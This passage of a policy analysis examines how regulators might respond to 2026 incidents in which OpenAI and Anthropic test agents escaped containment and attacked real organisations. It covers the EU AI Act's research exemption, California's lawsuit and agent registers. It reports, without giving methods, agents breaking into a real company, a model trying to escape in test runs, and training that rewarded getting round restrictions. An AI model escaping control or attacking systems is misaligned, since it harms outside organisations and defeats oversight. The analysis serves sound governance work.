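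Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, adds that officials want to know whether the agents hit any organisations based in the EU. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

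These powers don't depend on agent IDs. The AI Office can ask a company how it contained a model even if the office doesn't know which of several hundred instances sent a particular request. A weakness is that the office relies on the company to answer honestly and in full.

### The disputed research exemption

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the EU AI Act covers models that escape from tests. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers therefore argue that it doesn't cover the incidents, which happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

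Whether the exemption applies may depend on the model. It fits OpenAI's research model best, because OpenAI never intended to release it. It fits GPT-5.6 Sol less well, because OpenAI's first account contrasted Sol with a "pre-release" model, which suggests that Sol was already on the market. A developer's duties for a marketed model don't obviously end when the developer tests it again.

The Act also withholds the exemption from tests "in real world conditions". That phrase is meant for planned trials outside the laboratory, and neither company planned this attack, but the target was a working business, so a court could reasonably go either way. The companies might also argue that the Commission can't fine them for conduct before 2 August, when its powers began, although that wouldn't help them with later failures.

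Lawmakers had good reason to protect research, since a university shouldn't need a regulator's approval to train a small model and see what it does. But the exemption makes less sense for a company testing its most capable model, unreleased and with its safeguards switched off. A narrower exemption could cover tests only while they stay contained, or exclude models above a certain level of capability.

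### Other ways to reach a developer

The AI Act also requires registration of high-risk systems, but not of models or agents in general. Before a provider sells a system for a sensitive purpose, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets a benefit, it must register itself and the system in an EU database. Public bodies that use such systems must also register their use. The entry covers what the system is for, broadly how it works and where it is on sale. Most entries are public, though those for policing and migration aren't. The EU has put off most of the high-risk duties until late 2027.

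An agent that screens job applicants would need an entry, while one that books flights generally wouldn't. Each product has one entry, however many instances a customer runs. As with most of the other registers, the rules don't expressly require the entry to name the underlying model.

California has used much older law. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and creating a public nuisance. It alleges that the company developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about how closely it supervised its tests. OpenAI replied that it was working on the problem and that the case targets something "every major AI lab" faces, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). Other labs may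 well face the same problem, but that is a better reason to sue more companies than to drop this case.

| Tool | Who answers | What brings it into play | Does it cover the summer's tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules on general-purpose models | The model's developer | Putting a model on the market | Disputed |
| EU high-risk register | The system's provider, and public bodies that use it | A sensitive use, such as hiring | No |
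| California's lawsuit | OpenAI | Conduct that allegedly endangered and misled the public | Yes, if the court accepts the claims |

### How agent-level oversight could help

A regulator that wants to act against a developer needs evidence, and the developer has most of it. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports California's allegation that OpenAI answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted messages. Officials could check a company's account against records from the services that agents visit. This is probably the best reason for a developer's regulator to want agent IDs.

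The IDs would be most useful if they named the model release. In the UK institute's tests, the 19 actions came from two known models, so it was obvious which companies to ask. Once agents are in use, officials could look for clusters of reports if shops and councils included the release name, the date and the type of task in each one. They wouldn't need the user's name, so the loss of privacy would be fairly small.

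The same records could help to compare developers if someone also counts the tasks that go well. Anthropic found six break-ins in 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. To compare this rate with OpenAI's, a regulator would need OpenAI's total number of runs, from tests of similar difficulty. The regulator would also need enough data. Suppose two releases each perform ten million tasks, with 100 incidents for one and 40 for the other. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. With only 100,000 tasks each, the regulator would expect one incident for the first release and fewer than one for the second, which is too few to compare them.

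A model's measured rate of dangerous behaviour also depends on how it is run and tested. OpenAI later found that its model's rate of attempts to compromise infrastructure in the hacking test could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software that ChatGPT normally uses. A release can therefore look dangerous because one large deployer runs it badly. Mills gives another example, from Anthropic's Opus 5.5, which tried to escape in 1.5% of certain test runs. Escape was the only solution in those tests, so comparing the figure with another company's ordinary results would be misleading.

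Comparing companies' incident records would also require rules on how thoroughly each company must search for incidents. Anthropic found its cases by reviewing old runs, and a company that never did so would report fewer. Regulators could require every company to search a random sample of its runs using the same method, and could set heavier penalties for failing to report an incident than for the incident itself.

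A register could also speed up some recalls. A developer that hosts a faulty model can switch it off without knowing who the users are. If the model has been downloaded, officials could use a register that names the release to find out whom to warn, though they would miss deployers who hadn't registered.

### How it could hinder

Most coverage of the summer's incidents uses the word "rogue", which encourages people to see the agents as culprits, even though the developer had decided to test them without their usual safeguards. California's complaint objects to that decision and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". A formal system of agent offences could entrench the habit of blaming agents, because every incident would begin with a case file on an agent.

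Once agents are in public use, blame is more likely to shift to their operators, because a developer can point to the operator's entry in the register and to its own terms of service. Forming a company around each agent could shield the agent's owner, and would also put another layer between the developer and the operator. Anthropic responded better to its own incidents, saying it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", even though the error also involved Irregular. A company facing large damages might be less willing to accept responsibility.

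Regulators could also run out of time. If an authority had to open a file on each of 30,000 agent incidents, and each file took four hours, the work would take 120,000 hours, or about a year for 70 people. The AI Office would get more from the same 70 people if they examined how a handful of developers train and test their models. Software could sort the simple cases, but officials would still have to decide what to look for.

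Four of Anthropic's six runs used the same model on the same exercise, and all four attacked the same real company. They involved one faulty set-up and one model that didn't stop when it should have. An agent-level system could record four offenders, but penalising those four instances would have left both the set-up and the model in place.

### A shared fault in a million instances

Suppose a model runs as a million instances, each doing ten tasks a day, and in one of every 100,000 tasks a fault makes the agent do something harmful, such as sending a customer's file to the wrong person. The fault would cause about 100 harmful acts a day.

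1,000,000 instances × 10 tasks × 1/100,000 = 100 incidents a day

An authority finds all 100 offending instances by evening and removes them. The other 999,900 have the same fault, so it can expect 99.99 incidents the next day.

| Response | Expected incidents the next day | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | None |
| Remove the 100 offending instances | 99.99 | 0.01% |
| Fix the model so that the fault rate halves | 50 | 50% |

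If the authority repeated this every day and nobody replaced the instances it removed, halving the number of incidents would take about 19 years. In practice, the deployers would start new copies the same evening, so the removals would achieve nothing.

Individual deployers would also find the fault hard to recognise. A deployer with a thousand instances would see about one incident every ten days and could easily put it down to bad luck. Someone has to combine the reports from all the deployers to see that the incidents involve the same model. Agent records are valuable as evidence for fixing that model rather than as a list of agents to punish.

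The result changes if a few principals cause most of the harm. Suppose that 80 of the 100 daily incidents are frauds ordered by five people and only 20 come from the fault. Blocking those five people cuts incidents by 80%, while halving the fault rate cuts them by 10%. More generally, let *s* be the share of incidents that the bad principals cause and *h* the share of the faults that a fix removes. Blocking the principals does more good when:

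*s* > *h*(1 − *s*)

Blocking the principals prevents more incidents than a fix that halves the fault rate if the principals cause more than a third of the incidents. If half of the harm they cause returns under new accounts, the threshold rises to a half. The authority would have to block the five people themselves, since they could easily replace any agents it blocked.

Agent-level measures can also take effect sooner than a proper fix. If the fix takes three weeks, the fault will cause about 2,100 incidents in the meantime. A temporary rule requiring every agent on that release to ask before sending a file could prevent many of them from the first day. But the rule works because it covers all the copies, including those that have done nothing wrong yet.

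### Regulating companies or regulating uses

Fixing the model wouldn't have been enough at OpenAI or Anthropic, because both companies had failures of management and research practice that could recur with the next model. OpenAI left its best monitor off and kept a test running after an alert. Its training had also rewarded some agents for getting round restrictions, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the Hugging Face incident came from a set that none of its models had ever solved. Anthropic didn't check whether its partner's test machines were connected to the internet.

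Entity-based regulation places duties on a company as a whole instead of on each model or product. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for it in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a policy research institute. They proposed using features of the business, such as its spending on AI research, to decide which developers to regulate. Bank supervision already works somewhat like this, since supervisors examine how a bank manages risk without waiting for a particular loan to fail. Inspectors at an AI company could ask who can stop a test, whether staff can report concerns and what happened after the last alert. The rules could cover unreleased models from the start, which would avoid much of the argument about the EU's research exemption.

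Regulating companies has drawbacks. Inspectors would need access to some of the industry's most valuable secrets and enough expertise to understand them. A company that passes its inspections could cite that in its defence when something goes wrong. Any threshold based on size will also miss some dangerous developers. California's 2025 law on advanced models reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, but a much smaller firm could retrain a downloaded model for hacking.

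One reason to regulate uses is that the same model can write a birthday poem or assess a benefit claim, and only the second use can leave someone unable to pay their rent. Rules about uses place the burden on the uses that can cause harm, and they let regulators who already understand medicine or lending apply that knowledge. They spare researchers and hobbyists, and they apply to downloaded models as much as to hosted ones. The EU's high-risk rules follow this approach.

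Rules about uses would have missed the summer's incidents, because nobody had yet put the agents to any use. They are also slow to deal with a fault that appears in many sectors, since the health regulator and the banking regulator may each see a few odd cases and never compare them. But such rules may be the only ones available for the small firm with the downloaded hacking model, backed by ordinary criminal law and by whichever bank or hosting company first notices the misuse.
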